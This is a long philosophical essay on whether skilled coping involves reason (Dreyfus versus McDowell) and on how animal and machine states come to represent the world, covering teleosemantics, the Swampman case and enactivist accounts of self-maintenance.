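Dreyfus's favourite example was Chuck Knoblauch, the New York Yankees' second baseman. Knoblauch had been the best infielder of the year, but after he began to think about the mechanics of his throw, he often threw erratically, once into a spectator's face. He could still make difficult plays that left him no time to think. Dreyfus concluded that we are "only part-time rational animals".

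*Agent and Person* answers that this is irrelevant, because McDowell never equated reason with paying attention. The woman at the signpost acts for a reason although she gives it no thought. McDowell suggested that Knoblauch had tried to turn parts of his throw into separate actions. Normally a player simply throws to first base, without separately controlling the movements of the elbow and wrist. Dreyfus accepted this explanation but still thought that milder forms of self-monitoring, even noticing that things are going well, make an expert perform worse.

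By his last reply in 2007, Dreyfus had stopped accusing McDowell of making reason too detached. He objected instead to McDowell's claim that there is always an "I do" in action. In what athletes call flow, he argued, there is no "I" at all. Jean-Paul Sartre had said the same of someone running after a streetcar, who is aware of the streetcar and not of himself. Dreyfus had also heard a chess grandmaster say that, under extreme time pressure, he sometimes finds his arm making a move before he can take in the position.

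Dreyfus also accused McDowell of a simpler mistake, that of inferring from the fact that people *can* give reasons that this capacity is at work in everything they do. Dreyfus is right that this doesn't follow, because we exercise a capacity on some occasions and not on others. Anna can do arithmetic, but she isn't doing any while she ties her shoes. The remark on the bus doesn't fully answer this objection. It shows that a capacity can be at work without effort, but not that the capacity to give reasons is always at work.

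McDowell's signpost example suggests that we can test particular cases by asking people why they did what they did. Someone who is asked why she went to the door will say that she was going home, but if we ask why she spread her fingers to that width as she reached for the doorknob, she will probably say that she didn't know she had. Reason seems to be involved in her leaving but not, in the same way, in the shape of her hand. Dreyfus comes close to this view when he grants that an "I" plans and starts an action such as eating dinner or going for a walk, and denies only that we experience an "I" in the smaller movements that contribute to it. McDowell relies on a similar distinction to explain what went wrong with Knoblauch. If both kept to this distinction, much of their disagreement about skill would disappear.

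Dreyfus and McDowell would still disagree about who is doing the reaching. Dreyfus says that our hands and arms are "masters of everyday coping". McDowell objects that if we distinguish a person from her body and then give the body abilities like a person's, we have one person too many. Dreyfus can reply that the coping is hers because she can stop it at any moment. But she can also hold her breath, and her ordinary breathing is still not something she does for a reason or has to answer for.

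Dreyfus later took a more extreme position. In his chapter for a 2013 collection on the debate, he writes of "mind-free" activity and compares Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers, as Zahavi (2012) reports in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*. Zahavi asks how anyone could describe what such coping is like if it is unconscious. This is a serious difficulty for Dreyfus, because his case against McDowell rests largely on what absorbed action is like for the person doing it.

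### Infants and other animals

McDowell also faces the opposite difficulty, since he seems to separate adult humans too sharply from other creatures. According to *Mind and World*, infants and other animals feel pain but have no "experience" of pain or of anything outside them. To experience pain in McDowell's demanding sense, one has to understand it as a case of someone's being in pain, which could happen to another person or at another time. He credits animals instead with sentience and a "proto-subjectivity". Marino reports objections from several philosophers. Alasdair MacIntyre complains that McDowell and Gadamer play down how much the intelligence of dolphins and chimpanzees resembles human rationality. Hilary Putnam, who otherwise agreed with much of McDowell's view of perception, thought that animals' ability to tell things apart lies on a continuum with human concepts. He thought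 McDowell was wrong to require both self-consciousness and critical reflection for having concepts.

Zahavi thinks that infants are a more pressing problem than other animals, because infants do become thinkers. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, describes how views like McDowell's usually explain this change. A child first does what is correct without having reasons for it, then gradually understands what she is doing, and finally masters the practice. The middle stage is the hardest to explain. Suppose a two-year-old says "hot" and backs away from the stove. She may be giving a reason, or she may have learned to make a certain noise near stoves. It would be surprising if she passed from one to the other on a particular day.

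McDowell could accept that the change is gradual. Children learn to read gradually, yet reading a page is a different kind of thing from recognising a few shapes on it. But he would still have to say what the world is like for a child halfway through the change, and an account that contrasts mere animals with full thinkers offers no obvious way to do this.

In a later lecture, *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*, McDowell said that the perceptual knowledge of rational animals is a sophisticated species of a genus that also includes more primitive forms found in other animals and young children. He also allowed that one theory of how perceptual systems extract information may apply to all of them. This brings him closer to Putnam, though he still holds that rational animals perceive in a distinct way.

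### Can an invitation justify a belief?

Dreyfus has to explain how coping can support what people believe. He says that solicitations provide the background on which rational thought depends. *Agent and Person* replies that if a solicitation is only a force that attracts or repels a body, then, like a drop in temperature or a blow to the head, it could cause a belief but not justify one. In that case, Dreyfus has fallen for the Myth of the Given after all. Dreyfus had objected that his Given is not supposed to be certain, since solicitations can mislead us. But the problem, as McDowell understands the Myth, is that a mere force cannot justify a belief, whether or not the Given is certain.

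This objection treats solicitations too much like pushes. If someone shapes her hand for a round knob and meets a lever, her response was wrong for that door. Dreyfus insists that such responses are directed at the situation and can succeed or fail. Merleau-Ponty called this directedness motor intentionality. Some philosophers go further and argue that affordances give perception non-conceptual content, which a creature can have without the concepts we would use to state it. When an experienced crawler in Karen Adolph's experiments held back from a slope, it is natural to say that the slope looked too steep to her, and that it might have looked too steep when it wasn't, although she had no concept of a slope.

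If that is right, Dreyfus does not have to choose between concepts and mere pushes. But the possibility of failure is not enough to show that it is right. The hand that closes on the lever fails to open the door, but so does a key that doesn't fit, and the key represents nothing. A defender of non-conceptual content has to show that the infant's state was *inaccurate*, not only that it led her to do something unhelpful.

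Even accurate non-conceptual content would leave open McDowell's question about justification. Suppose the slope looks too steep to an adult, just as it did to the infant. If she believes it is too steep because she knows she is good at judging slopes, she is relying on a further belief that certainly involves concepts. Many philosophers would answer that she needs no such knowledge, because a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Dreyfus could adopt this answer, but McDowell would say it leaves out what is distinctive of a rational animal, which is that what she sees can be *her* reason. Dreyfus admitted that phenomenologists owe an account of how absorbed experience turns into thought about objects and their properties.

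Zahavi rejects an assumption he thinks Dreyfus and McDowell share, that the mind is tied to concepts, language and reasons. On his reading, they differ only about whether the mind, so understood, is present in absorbed coping. Zahavi thinks that infants, many animals and absorbed adults are all subjects of experience, and that they don't need concepts to be so. This view would let Dreyfus avoid the problem of the sleepwalking swimmers and McDowell avoid the awkward remarks about pain. It does not show how experience justifies belief, which is the problem that led McDowell to put concepts into experience.

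### Two ways of being directed at the world

Being directed at the world may therefore mean responding more or less well to things around one, as the cat does when it goes through the hole. It may also mean grasping facts, as the woman does when she judges that the hole is forty centimetres wide. She can find out that she was wrong and change her mind for that reason, but nothing in the cat's behaviour at the hole shows that it can do the same.

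Dreyfus pictured coping as the ground floor of a building and thought as the upper floor, although he later offered to speak of a background instead. McDowell rejects the picture of separate floors. He thinks that learning a language changes how a person perceives, so she doesn't have a cat's awareness of a hole with a judgement added to it. Human awareness is a kind of animal awareness in the way that red is a kind of colour, and nobody could make red by adding redness to plain colour. On this view, we could not take away a person's animal awareness and leave her grasp of facts intact.

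McDowell supports part of this with Kant's remark, quoted in Pietroski's discussion of the book, that "thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind". Concepts that had no connection with what anyone perceives would not be about anything, so thought depends on the senses. But this argument shows only that a thinker needs perception, not that it must experience hunger or danger. When McDowell calls reason "our own special way of living an animal life", he describes how human beings came to have it. He would need a further argument to show that nothing could grasp facts in any other way, including a system that had language but had never lived as an animal.

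## Does usefulness for survival fix what a state represents?

McDowell holds that a frog becomes informed about its surroundings because it lives competently in them. He doesn't explain how a particular state of the frog comes to be about food, for example, rather than a moving speck. Defenders of teleosemantics explain this in terms of biological function. On their view, a state has the function of tracking something, or of helping the animal deal with it, because natural selection or a similar process favoured the state for doing so. The state represents that thing, and an error is, roughly, a failure of function. Teleosemantics is the most fully developed version of the thesis that a state is about the world because it helps a creature cope.

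### Functions and errors

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump because pumping, not thumping, kept the ancestors of today's animals alive, and today's animals have hearts as a result. Most defenders of teleosemantics understand functions in terms of past selection, so a part can have a function it cannot perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if it secretes none. The gland falls short of a standard that no owner set, unlike the drinks machine in Panama, which made mistakes only by its owners' standards.

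Causes alone don't supply a standard by which a state can be mistaken. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it. Joan glimpses a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. Since either a cat or a small fox can cause her belief, the belief must be that there is a cat or a small fox, which is true. Every apparent mistake would turn out to be true in the same way. But if her state has the function of occurring when there is a cat, it can fail in that function when a fox causes it.

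Not every function gives rise to content, since a failing heart isn't wrong about anything. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about which functions do.

### Dretske's bacteria

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition. Indicating something means carrying information about it in Dretske's strict sense, so nothing can indicate falsely. But a state whose function is to indicate flies may occur when there is no fly, just as the damaged gland may produce no melatonin.

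Dretske saw a problem with this in the case of marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the function of the bacteria's magnets is to indicate where oxygen is scarce, this is a natural case of error. If their function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, there is no error, because the bar magnet really has changed that direction. Selection seems to have favoured the magnets for indicating both, since they indicated the lack of oxygen only by indicating the field.

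A second sense organ would not solve the problem. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by its darkness, their state might have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new signs of the same thing. A dog may learn that its owner is home from the sound of a car, then a key in the lock, then a coat on a hook. Because the dog could always learn another sign, he argued, its state must represent the owner rather than the signs. But many animals seem to perceive distant things without having learned to, and Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement as a general condition on content.

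His theory does not clearly settle what the frog's signal represents. The signal does not strictly indicate flies if a drifting seed can also set it off. It may indicate small dark moving things, but then it also indicates the pattern of light they cast on the frog's retina. If the frog has only one way of detecting prey, the theory gives no reason to say that the signal represents the things rather than the light.

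### Millikan and the users of a signal

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear them run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, says that each call is true when the hearers' response would help them survive. Running up a tree is a good response to a leopard, so the first call means that there is a leopard.

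Millikan applies the same reasoning inside an animal. The frog's visual system produces a signal, which is used by a mechanism that shoots out the tongue and has the function of getting food. On Millikan's theory, the signal means whatever it had to correspond to on the past occasions when this mechanism succeeded and so helped frogs to leave descendants. It had to correspond to food at the time and place of the signal, because specks that weren't food never nourished a frog. The signal therefore means that there is frog food there, and it is false when an experimenter flicks a pellet past, even if the frog's eye and tongue work perfectly.

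The signal can be unreliable, as long as it has coincided with food often enough for frogs to benefit. A signal can also have a meaning in new circumstances. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar, with the angle between the dance and the vertical matching the angle between the nectar and the sun. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, credits Millikan with observing that a dance at exactly 42.5 degrees would have a definite meaning even if no bee had ever danced at that angle. This is because selection favoured the rule that matches the two angles, and that rule also applies to new angles.

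Frog food is an affordance in Gibson's sense, since what feeds a frog may not feed a horse. Gibson's followers often deny that perception involves representation, but Prosser (2011), in *Affordances and Phenomenal Character in Spatial Perception*, finds that their arguments do not show that animals cannot represent affordances. McDowell would not say that the frog sees food as food, because frogs starve when the food around them doesn't move. Millikan can reply that a frog may represent some things as food without being able to recognise all food.

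Millikan's theory has trouble keeping the content of the frog's signal simple. Frogs didn't benefit from eating infected flies, or from catching flies when a crow was nearby. Neander objected that the signal should then mean "food that is not infected, when no crow is near", and so on. Millikan answers that the light reaching the frog carries no information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of matching its signals to them. This answer is open to doubt, because if most flies are healthy, a small dark moving thing is a fairly good sign of a healthy fly, just as it is of food.

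The philosopher Paul Pietroski devised a more awkward case, about colour-blind creatures called kimu who live among predators called snorf. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red triggers and that they enjoy. They climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red of the sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from the snorf, who hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction, and no kimu represents red. Yet if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk towards them, and a modern kimu might not recognise a snorf right in front of it.

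Millikan accepts the conclusion. She points out that something can look nutritious only by way of some other property, so a theory has to allow animals to represent more than what triggers their states. This is a fair point about food, but a frog eats what it catches, whereas the kimu never interact with the snorf.

### Neander and the causes of a signal

Neander looks at how an animal produces a state. A visual system responds to something when that thing causes a change in the system, and selection can favour a system for responding in this way. On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents the kind of cause the system has the function of responding to.

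The theory begins with what can affect the frog's eye. An object can affect it by being small, dark and moving, but its nutritional value makes no difference. Selection could not have favoured frogs for being sensitive to nutritional value, because none of them were. The signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, which is close to what McDowell thought the frog could learn. Similarly, the kimu represent red.

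Neander adds a condition to exclude the light on the retina. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the signal is about the object. For the bacteria, the same approach rules out oxygen, which has no effect on their magnets, and leaves a magnetic field. It is harder to say whether the bar magnet then causes an error, since this depends on whether the relevant cause is the Earth's field or whatever field is present.

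On this theory, a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake, though frogs can still get things wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs, and Neander would count their signals as false. The theories also agree that a frog's state is wrong when it snaps at empty air because someone has stimulated its optic nerve, since neither food nor a small dark thing is there. But McDowell's paper left open whether such a frog had merely failed to learn anything.

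### Can selection decide between fly, food and speck?

Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection could not settle what the frog's signal means. Suppose that flies are the only small dark moving things where the frog lives. A frog that snaps at flies then also snaps at small dark moving things, with the same benefit. Fodor argued that if we can describe the signal's function either way, the function does not determine whether the signal means "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

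Fodor returned to the point in a later essay, *Against Darwinism*. If flies are the "ambient black nuisances", then anyone who selects a mechanism that catches flies has also selected one that catches ambient black nuisances. But selecting it *for* catching flies is not the same as selecting it *for* catching ambient black nuisances. Fodor thought that the process of selection could not distinguish between these two kinds of selecting *for*.

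However, we do seem able to distinguish between properties that occur together by looking at their effects. Suppose a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green. The balls at the bottom are both small and green, but they got through because they are small, and would have done so in any color. Similarly, catching flies helped frogs because flies are nutritious, and catching equally black things made of soot would not have helped. *Darwin and Disjunction* makes a related reply to Fodor, that a state solves a selection problem only under some descriptions. The frog's state is a solution when described as a way of finding food, but not as a way of finding black things, because the problem frogs faced was finding food.

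This answers Fodor's argument but raises another difficulty, because more than one property of the fly played a causal part. Neander gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, where they found better pasture, became healthier and left more young. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Likewise, the fly's darkness and movement explain why the frog shot out its tongue, and the fly's nutrients explain why this benefited the frog. Millikan bases the signal's content on the nutrients and Neander bases it on the darkness and movement, and they could still disagree about this if they agreed about every event in the history of frogs.

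Nicholas Agar combines the two answers into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez thinks the signal represents the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, so it means something like "fly". Shea considers a frog that finds places to spawn by the look and smell of pitcher plants, which hold almost all the small pools in its forest. Martínez's approach suggests that the frog represents the plants. Shea thinks it represents water, because spawning in a pool outside a pitcher plant would succeed just as well.

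Which content we assign may depend on what we want to explain. Neander argues that scientists who study how toads track prey need to describe what toads can detect, and "small, dark and moving" does this better than "food". Shea wants content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. A toad that moves somewhere full of small black things that aren't flies will go hungry, and we can't explain why by saying that it correctly represents each one as small and black. Both explanations are useful and need not compete. But if the choice depends on our interests, it is hard to see how the toad's state could have a single content regardless of how anyone describes it.

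Some teleosemanticists accept a degree of indeterminacy. Shea says that the frog represents something "flyish" at a place, and that there is no fact about whether this means a flying insect or a flying nutritious object. Karl Bergman compares such indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it need not extend to human beliefs. Accepting indeterminacy seems reasonable when the choice is between "insect" and "nutritious object". It is harder to accept when the choice is between food and specks, because whether the frog is wrong about the pellet depends on which of these it represents.

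### False alarms

Tyler Burge objects in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that biological success and accuracy are different things. Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle that might be a fox. It loses 100 units of fitness on average if it fails to flee from a fox, 1 unit if it flees from nothing, and a negligible amount if it escapes a fox. If p is the chance of a fox, the average loss is 100p for staying and 1 − p for fleeing, so fleeing is better whenever p is greater than 1/101, or about 1 in 100.

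Suppose the rabbit hears a thousand rustles, and foxes cause twenty of them. A rabbit that always stays loses 2,000 units, while one that always flees loses 980. Selection will favour the second rabbit, although 98 per cent of its alarms are false. Burge also imagines an animal for which each flight is good exercise and makes later escapes more likely, so even a false alarm benefits it. He concludes that an inaccurate state need not involve any biological failure.

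These cases refute the simple version of the coping thesis, which says that a state is true whenever acting on it helps. Teleosemanticists don't hold that version. Millikan would ask which rustles explain why fleeing spread among rabbits. The twenty made by foxes do, because without foxes each flight would have been a pure loss. The alarm therefore means that there is danger, and it is false the other 980 times, even if running was sensible. The theory even implies that selection can favour an animal that is usually wrong.

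A critic could reply that the alarm means only that there is at least a 1 per cent chance of a fox, in which case nearly all the alarms may be true. This content explains why the rabbit benefits from its policy, whereas the presence of a fox explains why a particular flight saves it. Millikan has a reason to prefer the reading on which the alarm means that a fox is present, since she looks to the occasions when a signal's users succeeded, but the alternative is not absurd. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, similarly doubts that Burge has shown that such an animal represents danger rather than something like a sudden change in its surroundings.

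Burge argues that there is a "root mismatch" between accuracy and function. Accuracy is a relation between a state and the world, and does not in itself aid survival. Running helps the rabbit survive, so the alarm has the function of making it run. Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, answers that by this standard hearts would not have the function of pumping blood, since pumping a fluid is not in itself a benefit either. A polar bear's white fur has the function of matching the snow, although matching a background helps the bear only because it hunts. Accuracy can contribute to survival in the same way, since a rabbit that represented the fox in the wrong place might run straight into it.

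Graham also points out that a part may have several functions. The alarm in Burge's example could serve both to exercise the animal and to represent danger, so it could do the first while failing at the second. Vicente reaches a similar conclusion from Dretske's theory. When selection favours a detector because of the movements it causes, the detector acquires the functions of causing those movements and of indicating what it already indicated, and it can fail at either one while performing the other.

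These replies show that accuracy can be a biological function, but not that function explains what accuracy is. Graham starts from states that already represent things and asks whether their accuracy is useful. Burge could accept Graham's answer and still hold that no biological facts make a state a representation. A teleosemanticist needs an account like Millikan's or Neander's to explain accuracy in terms of function.

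Burge also complains that such accounts imply that representation is almost everywhere. Millikan's theory arguably attributes it to all living things, including the magnetic bacteria, whose movements we can explain by magnetism and selection alone. Burge would restrict perceptual representation to animals with perceptual constancies, such as the ability to see a surface as the same colour in different lights. Peter Schulte replies that a teleosemanticist can simply add this requirement. The bacteria would then represent nothing, and the frog would qualify only if its visual system could, say, tell a near fly from a distant bird that takes up the same visual angle. This answers Burge's complaint by conceding that usefulness to a living thing is not sufficient for content.

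### A duplicate without a history

If function depends on history, then so does content. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical duplicate of him, which he called Swampman. Davidson's friends can't tell the two apart. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the standard theories his brain has no functions, and when he says that it is raining, he has no belief that could be true or false.

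Many people find this incredible, particularly if they think that Swampman would be conscious. If a tomato looked red to him, he would seem to have a state about the tomato. In defence of the theories, Millikan and Neander think that a Swampman with beliefs is like water that isn't H₂O, which people could easily imagine before anyone knew chemistry but which is impossible. Papineau allows that Swampman might have beliefs, but says that teleosemantics is about what content is in the actual world. This makes the theory easier to defend but less ambitious, because if something without a history could have beliefs, then having a belief can't consist in having the right history.

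Another option is to change the account of functions. Bence Nanay proposes that a part has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, and Rosa Cao describes a proposal that a trait's function is what it is now under selection pressure to do. Other philosophers appeal to how an organism currently maintains itself. On these accounts, Swampman's eyes might have functions as soon as he exists. Shea objects that definitions like Nanay's create far too many functions, because almost anything would contribute to survival in some circumstances. He adds that a benefit an action might bring later can't explain why an animal performs it now.

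Shea still requires a history, but a much shorter one. He imagines two monkeys that lightning creates in a swamp. One reaches for grapes and grasps them, while the other always reaches fifteen degrees to the right of them. Shea holds that at first neither gets anything right or wrong. Once the first monkey has fed itself for a while, its reaching has helped to keep it alive and has led it to learn, and from then on a miss counts as a failure. Shea accepts that Swampman begins without content, but thinks Swampman would acquire some soon after he started to interact with the world.

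### Functions from learning

Shea's theory covers relatively simple states inside a system, not human beliefs or conscious experiences. He calls an outcome a task function of a system if the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different conditions, and if there is a suitable explanation of why it does so. The explanation may be that selection favoured the outcome, that the system learned from feedback to produce it, or that producing it helped an organism stay alive. An internal state then represents a condition if its correspondence with that condition helps explain how the system performs its task.

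Shea illustrates this with a toy robot that moves along a line. One internal register, r, tracks its position, and another, t, holds a fixed value. The robot subtracts r from t and drives its wheels according to the difference, stopping when the difference is zero. Suppose a charger is 80 centimetres along the line and t is 80. If the robot starts at 30 centimetres, it computes a difference of 50 and moves forward until it reaches the charger. If a fault makes r read 20 too high, the robot stops at 60 and fails to charge. We can explain the robot's success or failure by whether r represented its position correctly.

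To call the second case a failure, we need a reason to think that the robot's task is to reach the charger and not the 60-centimetre mark. Shea suggests two possible reasons, that charging has kept the robot going in the past or that the robot has learned the charger's location. It could learn the location if, for example, t changed at random until the robot happened to charge and then stayed fixed, so that the robot kept returning to the same place. The explanation from survival fits Shea's own definition badly, because he allows survival to supply functions only in organisms. He introduced that restriction to exclude things such as a leaking gas hose, which persists because its gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* (2026) argues that persistence can't ground functions in Shea's theory at all. The explanation from learning isn't restricted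 to organisms.

Once learning can supply functions, they no longer have to serve survival. Shea's clearest example is a rat that learns to press a lever which stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever doesn't help the rat survive or breed, but it has become one of the rat's task functions. Similarly, a person in an experiment may learn to press a different key for each of two pictures in return for points. Shea regards cases in which the learned behaviour doesn't aid survival as marginal. He thinks that if they were the only cases in nature, content would probably not be an important explanatory category. But he says their content is genuine and "not merely" what he calls "as if" content, the only kind McDowell allows to the machinery inside an animal.

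Defenders of teleosemantics need learning, or something like it, to explain human thought in any case. Our ancestors didn't have more children because they could represent quarks, and thoughts about tomorrow can't have been caused by tomorrow. Millikan's answer is that mechanisms for learning have functions, and that what they produce inherits more specific functions. A mechanism that selection favoured for recognising faces can acquire the function of recognising one particular person whom no ancestor met. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, adds that a device can inherit a function it can't perform, if something went wrong when it was produced. It remains unclear how far this can explain thoughts about quarks or democracy.

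Millikan's account still depends on natural selection, because it requires the learning mechanism to have evolved. In Shea's theory, feedback can give a system functions whatever the origin of its capacity to learn, so artefacts can acquire functions this way too. Shea treats functions that come only from a designer's intentions as derived, like the meaning of a printed sentence. If an engineer sets t to 80, the robot's task derives from the engineer's intentions. But if the robot arrives at 80 through its own successes and failures, its task has the same kind of basis as the rat's, even though the robot is not alive and has no ancestors.

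An opponent may say that the robot's task is still the engineer's, since the engineer decided that charging would fix the value of t. But psychologists also decide when a monkey in an experiment will get juice, and nobody concludes that the monkey's states are about the world only because of the psychologist. Unlike the robot, though, the monkey wants its reward before the experiment begins. Shea thinks that we can explain what a creature has learned without explaining why the reward works on it, so on his theory this difference doesn't matter. Someone who holds that only a living thing can have original content must show that the difference does matter.

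## Must a system keep itself alive for anything to matter to it?

According to theories of content based on natural selection, an animal's past sets the standard by which its states can be right or wrong. According to a rival view, what the animal is doing now sets that standard. A frog dies unless it keeps feeding and breathing, so flies matter to it, and they would matter just as much if it had no ancestors. This view might also explain how a monkey that works for juice differs from a robot that learns the way to its charger, since the monkey needed to drink before any psychologist studied it.

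### Living things make themselves

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, started from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, a horse continually replaces the matter in its body and dies if it stops. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas argued that an organism is therefore free of any particular bit of matter but always needs more. He thought that because an organism has to keep itself in existence, its existence is a concern to it.

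Living things and fountains both keep their shape while matter passes through them, but nobody thinks a fountain is concerned about anything. In the early 1970s, Francisco Varela and Humberto Maturana, one of the biologists who had recorded from the frog's optic nerve, proposed that living things differ because they produce themselves, which they called autopoiesis. A fountain doesn't make its pump or basin, but a cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals from drifting apart, so neither would last without the other.

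The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* calls a system operationally closed when every process in it depends on other processes in it. Such a system still needs things from outside. A plant needs sunlight, but sunlight isn't part of the plant because nothing in the plant produces it. The edge of a system can also shift. Some spiders breathe underwater by trapping an air bubble in the hairs on their abdomens, and Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues count the bubble as part of what keeps the living system going.

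Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio use the related idea of organisational closure, which Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, explain in terms of constraints. A constraint shapes a process while staying unchanged, as an artery guides blood or a copper pipe guides water. Water does nothing to maintain the pipe, but the artery wall would die without the oxygen that blood carries. The blood moves only because the heart pumps it, and the heart gets its own oxygen through arteries. Organisational closure means that the parts of an organism maintain one another in this way.

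### What makes sugar food for a bacterium

A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds sugar by comparing the sugar's concentration now with its concentration a moment ago. The bacterium swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. If the concentration has been rising, it delays the next tumble. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, for two seconds when it is heading towards the sugar and for one second when it is heading away. One run in each direction then brings it 20 micrometres closer, about ten times its length, although it never steers.

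Sucrose has the same chemical structure wherever it is, but it is food only for something that can break it down and use the energy to keep going. Thompson (2011), one of the enactivists, philosophers who build on Maturana and Varela's work, says that bacteria swim toward higher concentrations of sucrose because it is food for them and more of it is better than less. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, similarly hold that what glucose means to a bacterium cannot be reduced to the chemistry of glucose. This need not be mysterious, because whether the sugar is food also depends on the bacterium's metabolism, just as whether ice will hold an animal also depends on the animal's weight.

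Self-production alone doesn't explain why more sugar is *better*. A cell either produces itself or doesn't, so a cell with an hour's supply of energy and one with a week's supply are equally alive. In 2005 Di Paolo therefore added a further requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive organism registers that its condition is getting worse and acts on this before it dies. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls to 10 units. A cell that merely produces itself may behave the same way at 50 units and at 11, whereas an adaptive cell might start searching for sugar at 30. Thompson thinks that something without adaptivity would not be recognisably alive.

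Barandiaran and Moreno agree that metabolism provides the standard, but argue that adaptivity also requires a regulating subsystem that is partly independent of the rest. *E. coli* has one. Receptors on its surface control its swimming, and they can respond to a chemical whether or not the cell digests it. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards fucose, a close relative of the sugar galactose, although fucose does not nourish it.

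This independence makes something like a mistake possible, because what attracts the bacterium can differ from what feeds it. But it also raises doubt about whether the bacterium's needs guide its behaviour at all. Deadly radiation is bad for people, yet it doesn't influence what they do unless they have an instrument to detect it. If the bacterium's receptors respond to sugar only because such receptors helped its ancestors, the enactivist has gone back to explaining its behaviour by natural selection. Enactivists have a better answer for some behaviour, because *E. coli*'s energy production also affects how it swims.

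### Error that the animal can detect

*The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2008) offers the most detailed account of how self-maintenance could lead to representation. Bickhard starts from the fact that an atom can last for billions of years with nothing going in or out, while a flame or a bacterium soon stops if sealed off from its surroundings. Whatever helps such a process continue serves a function for it. A heart that has stopped working still has the function of pumping, because the rest of the body depends on something in that place to pump.

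On this account, functions need no history. Bickhard borrows Millikan's example of a lion that, like Swampman, is an exact duplicate without a history. On the selection-based theories, its heart has no function, although it works exactly as the original lion's does. Bickhard concludes that functions, as those theories define them, make no difference to what an animal does. A defender of those theories could reply that history often determines what something is without affecting what it does now. For example, a mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, even though a stick could make an identical mark.

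Bickhard's argument about error is harder to answer. If the content of a frog's state lies in the history of its ancestors, the frog has no access to that content, so it cannot discover that its state is false. It also cannot check the state against the fly independently of its own perception. But animals learn from their errors, so they must sometimes detect them.

Bickhard explains this with a frog that has flies in two places and a worm in a third. When the frog's eye responds to one of the flies, the response only sorts the frog's surroundings into one type rather than another, which Bickhard doesn't count as representation. The response then sets up an indication that flicking the tongue to the left would lead to eating. Other indications point to the other fly and the worm, and the frog selects among them. As it flicks its tongue, it is prepared for what normally follows. If the fly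 has gone, something else happens, and the frog can register the difference because both its preparation and the actual result are inside it.

More complicated representations consist of many such indications. A child who has a toy block can turn it over to see the back, chew it or drop it. The child can still do these things after putting the block in a box and leaving the room, though they take a few extra steps, but not after someone burns the block. For Bickhard, representing the block means having an organised set of these possibilities that survives some changes and not others.

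Bickhard's account works well for a fly that escapes, but less well for the experimenter's pellet. The frog flicks its tongue, catches the pellet and swallows it, so everything it was immediately prepared for has happened. Whether it has made a mistake depends on whether it was also prepared for nourishment, which would come much later, if at all. Bickhard says that the frog anticipates "tongue flicking and eating", but swallowing a pellet might or might not count as eating. So the dispute over whether the frog perceives food or specks becomes a dispute about how far ahead it anticipates.

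### Good for and true of

Something can be bad for a living thing without anything being false. A drought harms an oak, and roots that grow into dry ground fail to help keep it alive, but neither requires the oak to have represented the ground as wet. Enactivists may be right that self-maintenance makes things good or bad for an organism, but they need a further step to show that the organism has states that are true or false of the world.

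Bickhard tries to explain how a system can be wrong about its surroundings by saying that an activity presupposes the conditions under which it will succeed. When a frog flicks its tongue, it implicitly assumes that its surroundings are the kind in which this leads to eating, and this assumption can be false. But he also says that the circulation of the blood presupposes that the heart is pumping. If the heart stops, the arteries can no longer help circulate blood, yet they were not wrong about the heart. "Presupposes" here seems to mean only "won't succeed without".

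Unlike an artery, the frog has options and is prepared for particular results. But an ordinary boiler can have something similar. Its controller opens the gas valve, waits five seconds for a sensor to detect a flame, and closes the valve if none appears. Bickhard would point out that the boiler does not maintain itself, so a failure to light is bad only for the householder. That is a good reason to deny that anything matters to the boiler, but less clearly a reason to deny that the controller detects an error. A failure matters to the frog because the frog maintains itself, and we might call the failure an error because the frog was prepared for a different result. If these explanations are separate, a machine might have false states even if nothing mattered to it.

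### Directed at the world without content

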